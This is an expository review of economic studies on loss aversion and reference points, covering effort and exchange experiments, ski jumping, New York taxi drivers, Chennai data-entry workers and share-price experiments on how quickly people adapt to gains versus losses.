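Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured people's loss aversion (λ) in two experiments. In the effort experiment, 500 people at the University of California, San Diego, transcribed rows of blurry Greek text. They first said how many rows they would do at each of 30 rates of pay, some fixed and some uncertain. If the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 30 cents, a person with a λ of 2 should work as much as she would for a fixed 15 cents. A person with a λ of 0.5 should work as if the rate were fixed at 22.5 cents, because she enjoys the possible gain more than she minds the possible loss.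 The researchers could therefore infer people's λ from how their effort changed with the spread between the two rates.

In the exchange experiment, 1,024 people in Bonn each found one of two objects in their cubicle. The pair was either a USB stick and a set of pens, or a picnic mat and a thermos. Participants rated how much they liked and wanted each object, and said which they would keep. The researchers treated an unusually strong preference for the assigned object as a sign of loss aversion, and an unusually strong preference for the other one as a sign of gain-seeking. They then tested each person with the other pair, so a liking for a particular object in the first pair couldn't explain their choices in the second test.

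The participants in the effort experiment also chose between lotteries, which provided another measure of λ. All three methods gave similar results:

| Method | Mean λ | Median λ | Share gain-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort at fixed and uncertain pay | 1.65 | 1.66 | 29% |
| Preferences between objects | 1.49 | 1.34 | 24% |
| Choices between lotteries | 1.48 | 1.42 | 28% |

The figures for effort leave out 47 people, most of whom either gave the same answer every time or gave answers that didn't fit the model's assumptions about how burdensome work is. Among the remaining 453, the estimates are clear enough to classify 39 percent as loss-averse and 11 percent as gain-seeking, but the other half could be neutral.

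A person's measured loss aversion could also differ considerably between methods. People's λ in the lotteries correlated at only 0.09 with their λ in the effort task and didn't predict how they reacted to a change in expectations. A person's attitude to losing money in a gamble may therefore reveal little about how she would react to another kind of loss, such as losing control over decisions.

### What happened when expectations changed

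In the effort experiment, people worked about 26 percent more in the high condition than in the low one, close to the increase Abeler and colleagues had found. The increase was larger for people with a higher λ, as the model predicts, although the correlation was a modest 0.18.

The gain-seeking participants were predicted to work less in the high condition, but on average they worked slightly more. The loss-averse participants worked more, as predicted, but the increase was smaller than their λ implied. Measurement error could explain some of this, since loss-averse people wrongly labeled gain-seeking would still work more. Something other than gain-loss utility could also have made everybody work a little more when $20 was likely.

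Every participant made choices in both conditions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. When Campos-Mercade and colleagues used only each person's first choice, the results were in the same direction but less precise.

The exchange experiment is a clearer example of an average that hides opposite reactions. People in the high condition had to swap their object half the time, whatever they chose, while people in the low condition were never forced to swap. In both conditions, 38 percent chose to trade, so this result alone shows no effect of expectations.

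The results changed once the researchers took λ into account. According to their fitted line, the threat of a forced swap lowered the share who chose to trade by about 23 percentage points among people with a λ of 0.5 and raised it by about 10 points among people with a λ of 2. Here the gain-seeking participants reacted as the model predicts, but the mildly loss-averse ones did not, because the effect changed direction at a λ of about 1.5 instead of 1. The pattern appeared in both the original 2015 sample of 607 people and a 2018 sample of 417, for which the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

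People with a high λ were less willing to trade than others in the low condition and more willing in the high condition. The first stage may have measured only how attached people get to whatever they have been given. That would explain the result in the low condition, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference in reactions. Attachment can't explain the result in the high condition, but expectations can, because a loss-averse person can trade to escape the uncertainty about which object she will end up with. This is the experiment's strongest evidence for the model, but the effect is small. The condition and the person's λ together account for about 2 percent of the variation in who traded.

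Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that earlier tests failed because they assumed universal loss aversion, not because expectations don't matter. That is plausible for tests that resemble theirs, such as the forced swaps in *Randomizing Endowments*. But nobody measured λ in the same way for participants in the earlier experiments, so the explanation remains a conjecture. It also doesn't account for Heffetz and List's finding that being assigned an object can affect choices largely independently of expectations.

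### Whether people notice the reference point

An expectation may also have little influence if people don't have it clearly in mind. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025), in *Varying reference-point salience*, a preliminary draft, look for this in professional ski jumping. At World Cup events, 50 jumpers compete in the first round of the main competition, and the best 30 advance to the second, where they compete for prize money. A jumper placed 30th before the event therefore has some reason to expect to advance, and one placed 31st has some reason to expect to be eliminated.

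A rule change made this cutoff easier to see. Until the 2016–17 season, the ten leading jumpers skipped the qualifying round, so a jumper really in 30th place appeared as 20th in the qualifying results. From 2017–18 everyone took part, and he appeared as 30th. All the jumpers knew the rules in both periods, so the change made their position more obvious without changing what they could work out about it.

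After the change, jumpers in 30th place were about 30 percentage points more likely to go through than jumpers in 31st place. Before it, the difference was 7.5 points and could easily have been chance. Krumer and colleagues conclude that the cutoff works as a reference point only when it stands out. The comparison involves only 89 jumps after the change and 104 before it. When they used a wider range of ranks to test whether the effect had grown, they estimated an increase of 18 to 22 points, with p-values between 0.044 and 0.081, which are borderline by the usual 0.05 standard.

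Nobody asked the jumpers what they expected, and it is debatable which competitor loss aversion should make try harder. Krumer and colleagues reason that a jumper who expects to go through tries harder because he has more to lose than his rival has to gain. An earlier basketball study used loss aversion to explain the opposite pattern, its finding that teams slightly behind at half-time were more likely to win, though later researchers couldn't reproduce this in other settings. If loss aversion can explain extra effort by either side, results from contests are weak evidence for it.

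Abeler and colleagues found that mentioning €3 to the students with the envelopes often wasn't enough to make them stop there, which suggests that a number has to matter to someone's gains and losses before it can serve as a reference point. The ski-jumping results suggest that it also has to be noticeable.

### More than one reference point

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that expectations influence the reference point. If people used only the status quo, neither the clustering at the fixed payment nor the opposite reactions to forced swaps would occur. But the effects are often smaller than the model predicts, and many people who choose between gambles appear to use the status quo or the amount they can be sure of getting. In a later review of research on the endowment effect, Ericson and Fuster suggest that the theory may need several reference points at once.

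A mixture of reference points would explain why the reactions are weak. For the loss-averse worker in the first table, another task was worth 8 cents more in the high condition than in the low one. If half of her gain-loss utility came from comparing her earnings with what she had before the experiment, the difference would shrink to 4 cents, because that comparison is the same in both conditions. Campos-Mercade and colleagues simulated such mixtures and found that the pattern in their data could still appear when expectations were only part of the reference point.

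Reference points may also adjust more slowly than the model assumes. If a worker's reference point had moved only halfway to her new expectations when she chose how much work to do, she would react as weakly as someone who permanently gave half the weight to the status quo. An experiment that records one choice shortly after the news can't distinguish between these two people. To do that, a researcher would have to vary the time between the news and the choice.

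## How fast the reference point moves after a change

The worker whose reference point has moved halfway to her new expectations is following the simplest description of gradual change, the partial-adjustment rule:

- R(next) = R + a(x − R)

Each period, a person's reference point R moves toward the outcome x by a fraction a of the gap between them, where a is the adjustment rate. If a worker's pay rises from 100 to 110 and her a is 0.5, her reference point rises from 100 to 105 after one period and to 107.5 after two. The three invented people who each had a gain and a loss also followed this rule.

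The table shows how much of a gap of 10 remains under a fast rate, a slow rate, and the lagged expectations of Kőszegi and Rabin's model. In that model, the reference point catches up completely one period after the news.

| Periods since the change | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 | Lagged expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 7.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0 |
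| 10 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 0 |

After n periods, the remaining gap is 10 × (1 − a)^n. Half the gap closes after one period at the fast rate, but this takes nearly seven periods at the slow rate. The gaps in all periods add up to 10/a, which is 20 at the fast rate and 100 at the slow one. If pleasure or pain is proportional to the gap, the slow adapter feels five times as much in total from the same change.

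A value of the rate a means little without the length of the period. A rate of 0.1 a day closes about 52 percent of the gap in a week, so a researcher measuring by day could report 0.1 and another measuring by week could report 0.52 for the same person.

The two theories also differ about when adaptation begins. The man in the example learns in January that he will have $100 less to spend in June. With lagged expectations, his reference point for June falls soon after the news. If it moved only towards outcomes he had experienced, it would not start to fall until June. It could also move gradually towards his new expectations.

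Song (2012), in *Three Essays on Development Economics and Behavioral Economics*, gave laboratory participants new information at different times. He found that they adjusted their reference points quickly, and that expectations mattered more than the status quo, though both had some influence. This favours the model with lagged expectations, but the experiment only measured adjustment within a laboratory session.

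### Taxi drivers and the last hour's money

Taxi drivers can choose when to stop work, and the meter records when they earn each dollar. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) used 2013 fare records from more than 37,000 New York cab drivers. They tested whether, among drivers who had worked equally long, those who had earned more were more likely to stop. The comparison controlled for each driver's habits, the time, the weather and the neighbourhood.

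When a driver finishes a trip 8.5 hours into his shift, there is a 13.2 percent chance that he will stop for the day. An extra 10 percent in accumulated earnings, about $26, raises that chance by 3 percent of its value, to roughly 13.6 percent. The effect depends heavily on when he earned the extra money:

| Hour in which the extra $26 came in | Change in the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours |
|---|---|
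| Eighth | +10.2% |
| Seventh | +7.9% |
| Sixth | +4.9% |
| Fifth | +3.6% |
| Any of the first four | Between −0.4% and +1.0%, none clearly different from zero |

Even the largest of these effects is modest. Ten more minutes of work raise the chance of stopping by over 7 percent.

The effect of timing is informative because most theories don't predict it. If a driver had a fixed daily target, earning $26 would bring him equally close to it at any time of day. If his target adjusted at once, it would also rise by $26 and he would be no closer. If his expectations lagged by an hour, money earned in the last hour would count in full and earlier money would not count at all. Thakral and Tô tried several lags of this kind, and none produced the gradual decline in the table.

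They therefore fitted a version of the partial-adjustment rule in which x is what the driver now expects to earn over the whole shift, so the reference point moves gradually toward his expectations. They estimated that it closes about 16 percent of the gap with each trip, or about 40 percent within an hour and 90 percent within four hours. An hour after a $26 surprise, the driver's reference point has risen by about $10, so he is still $16 ahead of it. After four hours, he is less than $3 ahead, and the money no longer gives him much reason to go home.

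The speed at which the reference point moves also affects estimates of loss aversion. When Thakral and Tô assumed that the reference point stayed fixed all day, they estimated that a dollar below it mattered 2.0 times as much as a dollar above it. When they let it move, the ratio rose to 2.6. A moving reference point might explain why Henry Farber found that income targets varied so much from one shift to the next.

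Thakral and Tô checked several other explanations. A driver might stop after a good hour because he expects a bad one next, but good hours tended to follow good hours. He might also be tired from working harder for the money, so they also ran the analysis using only the part of his earnings they could predict from the speed of nearby cabs. The estimates became less precise, but recent earnings still had a strong effect. New drivers didn't react more than experienced ones. Drivers who owned their cabs were probably not short of cash, but they reacted more strongly than others.

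### Who is still driving

A more awkward objection is that the mix of drivers still at work after eight hours may depend on what they earned earlier. Suppose there are 100 lively drivers and 100 tired ones, and none of them has a target. After a slow hour all the tired drivers go home, but after a good hour everyone stays. In the following hour, 10 percent of the lively drivers and 30 percent of any tired ones still working stop. The stopping rate is then 10 percent after the slow hour and 20 percent after the good one. An economist who couldn't see who was tired might conclude that higher earnings make people stop.

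Bessone and Pugliese (2021), in *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, show that this kind of selection can also make recent earnings appear to matter most. They tested this with 452 workers in Chennai who typed data for up to 28 days and largely chose their own hours. A computer randomly set their pay to 0.02 or 0.005 rupees per correct character about every half hour of typing. In the usual analysis, the workers looked much like the taxi drivers, because high pay in the previous four sessions raised the chance of quitting by 4.3 percentage points in total, and the most recent session had the largest effect.

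Bessone and Pugliese then looked only at workers whose pay had been low in the session just before. Anyone who keeps typing for low pay late in the day must be fairly energetic, so earlier pay no longer indicates who is tired. Among these workers, earlier high pay had no detectable effect on quitting. It also had no clear effect on output or breaks on days when everyone had a strong incentive to leave at exactly five o'clock, which ruled out selective quitting.

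This correction discards the most recent session, where a gradually moving reference point should have its largest effect. But if the reference point moved as slowly as Thakral and Tô estimate, pay from the session before that should still have mattered. It didn't, which counts against gradual adaptation in Chennai. However, the Chennai workers couldn't see their exact running total, which may have made it harder to aim for a particular total. Bessone and Pugliese also accept that both explanations can be true, and that selection may be weaker elsewhere because pay in Chennai varied fourfold and workers could easily see the variation.

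They can't apply their correction to taxis, because nobody observes the wage a driver expects from his next hour. But one pattern in the taxi records suggests that selection, which takes time to build up, isn't the whole explanation. Five hours into a shift, drivers stop after only about 2 percent of trips, so few tired drivers can have dropped out. Yet extra earnings already raise the chance of stopping by about the same proportion as they do later, and by 5.5 hours recent earnings already matter more than earlier ones. Selection may still have distorted the estimate of 40 percent an hour.

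### Estimating a hidden reference point

Thakral and Tô chose the form of the adjustment rule before estimating its speed. Petterson (2024) imposed less structure in *Estimation of a Latent Reference Point*, a working paper from the Centre for Studies in Economics and Finance in Naples. He treated the reference point as a hidden variable and inferred its movements from when drivers in the same 2013 records stopped work. In his model, the reference point has a predictable part, based on what drivers usually end up earning from a given position in the shift, and a remainder that can move in other ways. He estimated the model separately for each driver with more than 6,000 trips.

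Petterson simulated 100,000 shifts and added an income shock just after the eighth hour. A $25 gain immediately raised the reference point by about $31, which then settled about $20 above its original path. A $25 shortfall had almost no immediate effect and later lowered the reference point by less than $25. It took a shortfall of about $52 to lower the reference point as much as the $25 gain had raised it.

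In terms of the partial-adjustment rule, the rate after gains (a_G) was higher than the rate after losses (a_L), as Arkes and colleagues had found in the laboratory. But Petterson based these simulations on the estimates for one randomly chosen driver, and $25 is the smallest step in income that his model can represent. His estimates also varied between drivers, and for some the reference point hardly affected the value of money. The simulations show that asymmetric adaptation can fit one driver's choices, but they don't establish a typical rate for New York drivers.

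In his model, the reference point depended largely on expectations. It rose by $25 when a $25 gain also raised the driver's predicted income by $25, but didn't move when the prediction stayed the same. The jump of $31 is impossible under the simple rule if x is income itself, because a person can't close more than the whole gap. The jump could make sense if a good hour leads a driver to expect more good hours.

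Petterson also simulated shocks on the second trip of the day, but they hardly moved the reference point. He sees this as agreeing with Thakral and Tô, because recent earnings matter most in both studies. But in Thakral and Tô's model, early earnings stop mattering because the reference point has adjusted to them, while in Petterson's simulation the reference point barely reacts to them.

Bessone and Pugliese suggested that modeling a driver's whole sequence of decisions might solve the selection problem. Petterson's model does this, but the reference point is the only hidden variable in it that can persist from trip to trip. If a driver is tired all evening, some of the effect of his tiredness may therefore appear in the estimates as a change in his reference point.

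### The hold of the first price

Under the partial-adjustment rule, the first price a person sees gradually loses its influence on her reference point. If a is 0.5 and she has seen five prices in a row, the last one has half the weight in her reference point and the first has about 6 percent. A lower a leaves more weight on the first price, but that weight still shrinks with every new price. Among the prices in between, later ones always count for more than earlier ones.

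Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, tested this with 55 students in Mannheim. The students imagined that they had bought a share just before going on holiday and could watch its price but not trade. A computer drew the price path, and each student marked the selling price at which they would feel "neither happy nor unhappy". Each student did this for 63 paths, many in pairs that differed in only one respect, such as the purchase price or the highest price.

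The purchase price had the largest weight, at about 47 percent. The current price had about 24 percent, and the plain average of all the prices had most of the rest. The order of the prices in between made little difference. In four of the five pairs that tested it, the students' answers didn't differ reliably, and in the fifth the difference was in the opposite direction from the one the rule predicted.

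When the price went from €200 to €250 and back to €200, the average reference point was €6.11 higher than when the price stayed at €200 throughout. Under the rule, the middle price raises the reference point by a × (1 − a) × €50, which equals €6.11 only if a is about 0.14 or 0.86. If a is 0.14, the current price has a weight of only 14 percent, and if a is 0.86, the purchase price has a weight of about 2 percent. Neither fits the weights that the students gave across all the paths.

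Baucells and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their published article, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011), which calls reference prices "not recursive". Under a recursive rule, such as partial adjustment, a person forms her new reference point using only the old one and the latest price. The students they studied instead seemed to go back to the purchase price each time.

If people do this outside the laboratory, their adaptation may remain incomplete. A person who permanently gave her starting point a weight of 47 percent would never reduce a gap of 10 below 4.7. Her feelings would fade at first and then level off, so someone who measured only the early decline would wrongly expect them to disappear.

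But the students saw each path within seconds, owned no shares and received a flat €8. The purchase price was also on the screen when they answered, whereas people who have lived through a change have to remember what came before. Investors also have a practical reason to look back, since their profit depends on the purchase price. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an old starting point *can* remain a reference point than that it usually does.

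The analysis plan for another trial, *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence*, describes a 50-round investment game in which the screen shows both "starting earnings" and "current earnings". The starting figure stays the same throughout for one group and resets every round for the other. Comparing the groups should help to show whether people keep measuring their earnings from the start of the game, and whether resetting the displayed figure is enough to make them measure from a new point.

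### From hours to years

Even if 40 percent an hour is right for taxi fares, it can't be a general speed of adaptation. At that rate a person would adapt almost completely to any change within a day. That fits the drivers, whose earnings on one day had no significant effect on when they stopped the next, but it is too fast for people who permanently lose part of their income.

Thakral and Tô mention two studies of slower change. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues studied unemployed people in Hungary facing a cut in their benefits, and estimated that the reference point for income takes several months to adjust. Petterson says they found that people searched harder for work as the cut approached and eased off some time after it, as if they had got used to having less. Uri Simonsohn and George Loewenstein studied households that moved to another city. At first, how much these households would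 pay for housing depended on where they had lived before, but those that moved again within a year offset this influence.

The same person could adapt to a good hour within an afternoon but take half a year to adapt to a lower income. A driver has seen thousands of good and bad hours and knows they even out, while a benefit cut is rare, lasting and far more serious. Thakral and Tô note that the field studies differ in the size of the stakes, how often people face the decision, how familiar it is, and how closely they attend to it. Any of these differences might affect how fast people adapt, but the studies differ in too many ways at once to show which ones do.

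Whether the reference point has moved may also depend on more than how long ago the change happened. Thakral and Tô cite an argument by the economist Ori Heffetz that people have to internalise a new expectation before it becomes their reference point. Someone could then know about a change for a long time without adapting to it, if they hadn't internalised it.

None of these studies gives an adjustment rate for a change that unfolds over years, such as a gradual loss of human control to AI. An economist applying the partial-adjustment rule to such a change has to assume a value of a, and should try a wide range, because the evidence from taxi drivers and laboratory experiments can't narrow it down.

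## Evidence that people adapt faster to gains than to losses

People value an object more the longer they have owned it, and some of that extra value remains after they lose it. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein (1998) reported both patterns from four studies in *The Effect of Ownership History on the Valuation of Objects*. If the reference point adjusted immediately to each new situation, a new owner would value the object as much as a long-time owner, and a former owner would value it no more than someone who had never owned it. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein also conjectured that "adaptation to losses takes longer than adaptation to gains", so a researcher would have to wait longer to observe adaptation to losses. Ten years later, Arkes and colleagues published experiments on share prices that measured the difference.

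### A share that moves by $6

Arkes and colleagues asked finance students at Ohio State University to imagine that they had bought a share for $30 two months ago and were delighted to learn last month that it had risen to $36. The students then named the price the share would have to reach today to make them as happy as they had been last month. Other students read that the share had fallen to $24, and named the price that would make them just as sad as that news had.

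A student whose reference point is still $30 should answer $36, which is again $6 above it. If her reference point has moved all the way to $36, only $42 will please her as much. Her answer minus $36 therefore measures how far her reference point has moved, provided that her value function keeps its shape.

The 138 students who read about the gain answered $40.24 on average, which implies that their reference point had risen by $4.24. The 141 who read about the loss answered $21.49 on average, which implies a fall of $2.51. Under the partial-adjustment rule, the rate after gains (a_G) is 0.71 and the rate after losses (a_L) is 0.42, if one period is the month that the students imagined. Because these rates are averages, an a_G of 0.71 could mean that every student had adapted by 71 percent, or that 71 percent had adapted completely and the rest not at all.

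Arkes and colleagues also tried two variations. In one, the students imagined selling the share after the first price change and later buying it back at the same price. The researchers expected this to separate the first gain or loss from whatever came next, and adaptation increased to $5.84 after the gain and $3.07 after the loss. In the other, the students imagined owning two shares, one up $6 and one down $6, because most investors hold more than one. Their reference point moved by $3.82 for the share that rose and $1.55 for the one that fell, though only 47 students took part. Across all three versions, adaptation averaged $4.67 after gains and $2.55 after losses, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

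In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), the same team, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, put both questions to students at universities in China, Korea and Florida. They converted the prices into amounts that looked normal for local shares. The Chinese and Korean students behaved alike, so the researchers combined their results. The Asian students' adaptation averaged $6.15 after the gain and $4.21 after the loss, compared with $3.63 and $2.56 among the Americans. The researchers concluded that asymmetric adaptation is common to both cultures.

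### Dollars or percentages

These calculations treat a $6 change as equally large at any starting price. But people who follow share prices often think in percentages, and 20 percent of $36 is more money than 20 percent of $24.

Suppose a student has adapted completely in both stories and judges price changes by their percentage. The first gain was 20 percent, so she needs another 20 percent rise, from $36 to $43.20, to be equally pleased. The first loss was also 20 percent, so a further fall from $24 to $19.20 would make her equally sad. Subtracting in dollars gives an adaptation of $7.20 after the gain and $4.80 after the loss, so a researcher would report asymmetric adaptation even though she had adapted completely to both.

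One way to allow for this is to measure the price changes in logarithms, a scale on which equal proportional changes have equal size. For the first group of students, the shares of the original change that they had adapted to are:

- after the gain, ln(40.24/36) ÷ ln(36/30) = 0.61
- after the loss, ln(24/21.49) ÷ ln(30/24) = 0.50

The same calculation for all the questionnaires gives:

| Questionnaire | Adaptation in dollars, as a share of $6 (gain / loss) | Adaptation in logarithms, as a share of the first change (gain / loss) |
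|---|---|---|
| First study, one share | 71% / 42% | 61% / 50% |
| First study, share sold and bought back | 97% / 51% | 82% / 61% |
| First study, two shares | 64% / 26% | 55% / 30% |
| Second study, China and Korea | 103% / 70% | 86% / 86% |
| Second study, United States | 61% / 43% | 53% / 51% |

In the first study the asymmetry shrinks but remains between 11 and 25 percentage points. In the second it almost disappears. With ordinary percentages instead of logarithms, it reverses slightly, and people adapt more to losses than to gains (88 versus 85 percent in China and Korea, and 53 versus 50 percent in the United States).

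Arkes and colleagues did not make this calculation. It uses only the average answers, so the individual answers could overturn its result. Averaging each student's logarithm would narrow the gap further, because variation between students lowers the figure for gains and raises the figure for losses. Using medians, or averages without the most extreme answers, could widen or narrow the gap.

It is also uncertain whether the students thought in percentages. The Chinese and Korean students asked for $42.15 on average after the gain, more than the $42 that complete adaptation in dollars would produce, which hints that some did.

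A more expensive share would make a better test. If a $300 share moved by $6, a student who had fully adapted and thought in percentages would appear to have adapted by $6.12 after the gain and $5.88 after the loss. Any large difference in the answers would have to come from something other than thinking in percentages.

### Reading the reference point from a selling price

Arkes and colleagues had a different worry, that students answering their questionnaires might be forecasting the share price. Someone who expects a winning share to keep rising and a losing one to recover will name higher prices in both cases, which looks like faster adaptation to gains than to losses. The instructions said that prices were unpredictable, but the researchers also ran a version in which students could see that chance set the price.

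In this version, a student imagined buying a share for $50. The experimenter tossed a coin, which moved the price to $56 or $44. A second toss would add or subtract $4. Before that toss, the student named the lowest price at which she would sell.

Her asking price is evidence of her reference point because people treat risky gains and risky losses differently. If the share is at $56 and her reference point is still $50, both possible prices, $60 and $52, are gains. Because of diminishing sensitivity, a rise to $60 would add less pleasure than a fall to $52 would take away, so she will sell for less than $56. If her reference point is above $60, both prices are losses, and she will hold out for more than $56 because the chance of a smaller loss appeals to her. If her reference point is between the two prices, loss aversion also affects her asking price. The researchers assumed a value function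 and looked for the reference point at which she would value selling at her price and waiting for the coin toss equally.

They then repeated the test with money at stake. One hundred students at Ohio State and DePaul University each traded four shares with a purchase price of $20. Two rose to $26 and would end at either $30 or $22, and the other two fell to $14 and would end at either $18 or $10.

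After a student had named her lowest selling price, the researchers drew a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold at the offer. Otherwise, she kept the share for the coin toss. Her price determined whether she sold but not how much she received, so she had no reason to exaggerate it. She left with $15 to $25, depending on her trades. She had to sell one winning share and one losing share after the first price change and buy each back 10 to 25 minutes later.

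The second study used the same game with 386 students in China, Korea and the United States. The table shows the implied adaptation to a $6 gain and a $6 loss in each experiment, along with the exponent the researchers assumed for the value function. A lower exponent means stronger diminishing sensitivity.

| Experiment | Exponent | Share held throughout (gain / loss) | Share sold and bought back (gain / loss) |
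|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined share, coin toss | 0.2 | $6.34 / $5.49 | $6.40 / $5.49 |
| First paid experiment, United States | 0.2 | $5.75 / $5.13 | $6.10 / $5.55 |
| Second paid experiment, China and Korea | 0.5 | $6.65 / $5.54 | $6.41 / $5.10 |
| Second paid experiment, United States | 0.5 | $6.62 / $4.92 | $6.77 / $5.06 |

Adaptation is greater after the gain in every row, but in the first paid experiment the difference was only $0.59. The averages over all the shares in that experiment were $5.93 after a gain and $5.34 after a loss, so the students had adapted almost completely to both. Selling and buying back increased adaptation in the first paid experiment. In the second, it increased adaptation slightly among the Americans but reduced it among the Chinese and Koreans.

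The selling prices don't fit well with the questionnaires. In the questionnaires, American students had adapted to less than half of a loss after an imagined month, but the paid experiments imply that they adapted to more than 80 percent of it within a single session. The asymmetry was also larger in Asia in the questionnaires, but in the United States in the paid experiment, although the evidence for a cultural difference was borderline both times. Several adaptations to gains are larger than $6, which would mean that the reference point had risen above the price. This could happen if students expected the share to keep rising, but the coin was meant to prevent that expectation.

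### How much the assumed curve matters

Doubling a gain makes it 84 percent more valuable with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, but only 15 percent more valuable with the exponent of 0.2 that Arkes and colleagues used. They chose such a low exponent because, with higher ones, some selling prices don't correspond to any reference point.

For the second study, they measured the exponent with separate questionnaires and found averages of 0.84 in the United States and 0.97 in Asia. With these values, they could find a reference point for only 20 to 30 percent of the selling prices, so they used 0.5 instead, which let them keep at least 80 percent. If the measured exponents are right, most of the students did not set their prices the way the method assumes.

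Arkes and colleagues tested exponents from 0.2 to 0.9 with a range of values for λ, and found greater adaptation to gains in every combination. However, the method itself can produce such a gap. Suppose a student ignores reference points and asks for the average value of each gamble, $26 for the winner and $14 for the loser. A loss-averse person whose reference point was exactly $26 would ask for slightly less than $26, to avoid the risk of a loss. Under this method, an asking price of $26 therefore implies a reference point slightly above $26, and likewise for $14. A higher reference point counts as more adaptation after a gain but less after a loss, so the student appears to adapt more to gains than to losses.

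With a λ of 2.25 and an exponent of 0.2, this false gap is only about one cent. It grows to $0.78 when the exponent is 0.5, which may partly explain why the first paid experiment's results looked stronger when the researchers tried that value. With the λ of 1.89 that they used for Americans in the second study, the student would appear to have adapted by $6.27 to the gain and $5.73 to the loss. This $0.54 gap is about a third of the $1.70 they reported for shares held throughout.

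A gap between adaptation to gains and losses would also appear if students asked for slightly more than their true minimum price. At an exponent of 0.2, the method can place the reference point within a few cents of the asking price. Students who had adapted equally to gains and losses but added $0.30 to each price would then appear to have adapted by $0.30 too much after a gain and $0.30 too little after a loss. These errors would create a difference of $0.60, as large as the whole difference in the first paid experiment. Arkes and colleagues asked 46 of the students afterwards whether they had named their true minimum. More than 71 percent said they had, and the others showed no clear tendency to ask for too much or too little. That makes a large bias unlikely, but students might not notice a bias of 30 cents.

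One asking price can also fit two reference points. With an exponent of 0.2, a student who asks $24.77 for the winning share could have a reference point of about $24.77, which is most of the way to the new price. Or her reference point could still be $20, and she could be asking for less than $26 because both outcomes are gains. The high averages suggest that Arkes and colleagues generally chose the reference point nearer the asking price. If so, they would have counted students who had not adapted at all as having adapted by almost $5, and the method may partly explain the nearly complete adaptation in the paid experiments.

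Thinking in percentages is less likely to explain the results here than in the questionnaires. Students who valued the gambles that way would lower their asking price more for the cheap share than for the expensive one, which would make adaptation to losses look greater. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is some evidence that people adapt faster to gains, but the results give little indication of how large the asymmetry is.

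### The pull of the highest price

If a reference point rises faster than it falls, it should stay near the highest price a person has seen. With the rates from the first questionnaire, 0.71 after gains and 0.42 after losses, a share that goes from $30 to $36 and back leaves the reference point at $32.47, which is $2.47 above where it started. A share that goes from $30 to $24 and back leaves it at $29.27, only $0.73 below where it started.

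Gneezy (2005), in *Updating the Reference Level*, found faster adaptation to gains in an experiment on when people sell an asset. He gave students an imaginary asset whose price moved at random, and in each period they could sell it or keep it. They were more willing to sell when the price was at its highest point so far, and the assumption that this peak was their reference point fitted their decisions best. This inference assumes that people are most willing to sell at their reference point. Baucells and colleagues object that Gneezy did not test the peak statistically against other candidates, such as the average price, which is hard to separate from it.

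Baucells and colleagues found in their own experiment that the highest price had only a marginal influence on the reference point, and the lowest had almost none. This effect is weaker than the one Gneezy found, but it is in the direction that asymmetric adaptation predicts.

The peak had more weight in a later experiment that used longer price histories. In *Capital Gains Overhang with a Dynamic Reference Point*, Riley, Summers and Duxbury (2020) showed 169 American adults with some trading experience (average age 53) charts of real share prices covering six months to five years. For each chart, participants named the selling price at which they would feel neutral. In the researchers' preferred analysis, the purchase price had a weight of 0.43, the highest price of the past year 0.45 and the lowest 0.11. When they instead used the highest and lowest prices of the whole chart, the weights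 for those two prices were 0.29 and 0.14.

Riley and colleagues then tested these weights on several decades of American share prices. Shares trading above their holders' estimated reference point tend to do better over the following month, and estimates that included past highs and lows predicted these returns better than the purchase price alone. This suggests the result also holds outside experiments in which people look at charts.

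But the influence of a past high is only indirect evidence that people adapt faster to gains than to losses. In real share data, the highest price tends to move with the other prices on the chart, so it is difficult to separate their influences. An investor may also remember the peak as the price she wishes she had sold at. The peak would then act as a goal, and it could keep its influence even if her reference point otherwise adjusted equally fast in both directions.

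### Losing more than other people

In the share-price experiments, each person gained or lost alone. Chao, Ho and Qin (2017), in *Risk taking after absolute and relative wealth changes*, gave people others to compare themselves with. Participants chose between safe and risky payments, did a calculation task that left them richer or poorer, and then could revise their choices. Some had easy problems and others hard ones, so most ended up clearly ahead of or clearly behind the others in their session.

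People who had lost more than the others took more risks afterwards. Chao and colleagues infer that these participants had not fully adapted to their own loss or to having fallen behind, since people tend to gamble when they still feel below their reference point. Participants who had lost less than the others did not change their choices, and neither did those who had gained, whether more or less than the others.

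The lack of change after a gain would support asymmetric adaptation if it meant that people had quickly got used to the gain. But Chao and colleagues point out that someone who gains less than others is above her old reference point for money and below her old one for how she compares with others, and the two may cancel out even if she hasn't adapted to either. The same could be true of someone who loses less than others. Their main estimates also assume a λ of 1, though they tried another value as a check. The experiment is therefore evidence of incomplete adaptation to one kind of loss, but it doesn't show whether people adapt faster to gains.

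### One measurement after one change

Hal Arkes, David Hirshleifer, Danling Jiang and Sonya Lim ran both sets of experiments that measure adaptation to equal gains and losses. Each time, they found that people adapted more to gains than to losses, measured in dollars, with several hundred students in three countries. Other evidence is mostly indirect, such as the greater weight of past highs and Petterson's simulations for a single taxi driver. Arkes and colleagues also mention a 2005 working paper by Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi on how often investors look at their portfolios, which suggested that reference points adapt faster in rising markets than in falling ones.

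Share prices are also an unusual thing to adapt to. Everyone can see exactly how large the gain or loss is, it may reverse the next day, and anyone who regrets selling a share can usually buy it back. These things may not be true of losing a job, a skill or a say in decisions.

The experiments also measured each reference point only once after the price change, so they can show that it had moved further after a gain than after a loss by then, but not how it would have moved later. In a 2002 experiment by Chen and Rao, which Baucells and colleagues describe, participants went through two changes. They were happier when a loss was followed shortly by a gain that reversed it than when the gain came first, even though they ended with the same amount either way. This suggests that their reference point had already moved part of the way after the first change, but it doesn't show how fast people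 adapt to gains or to losses.

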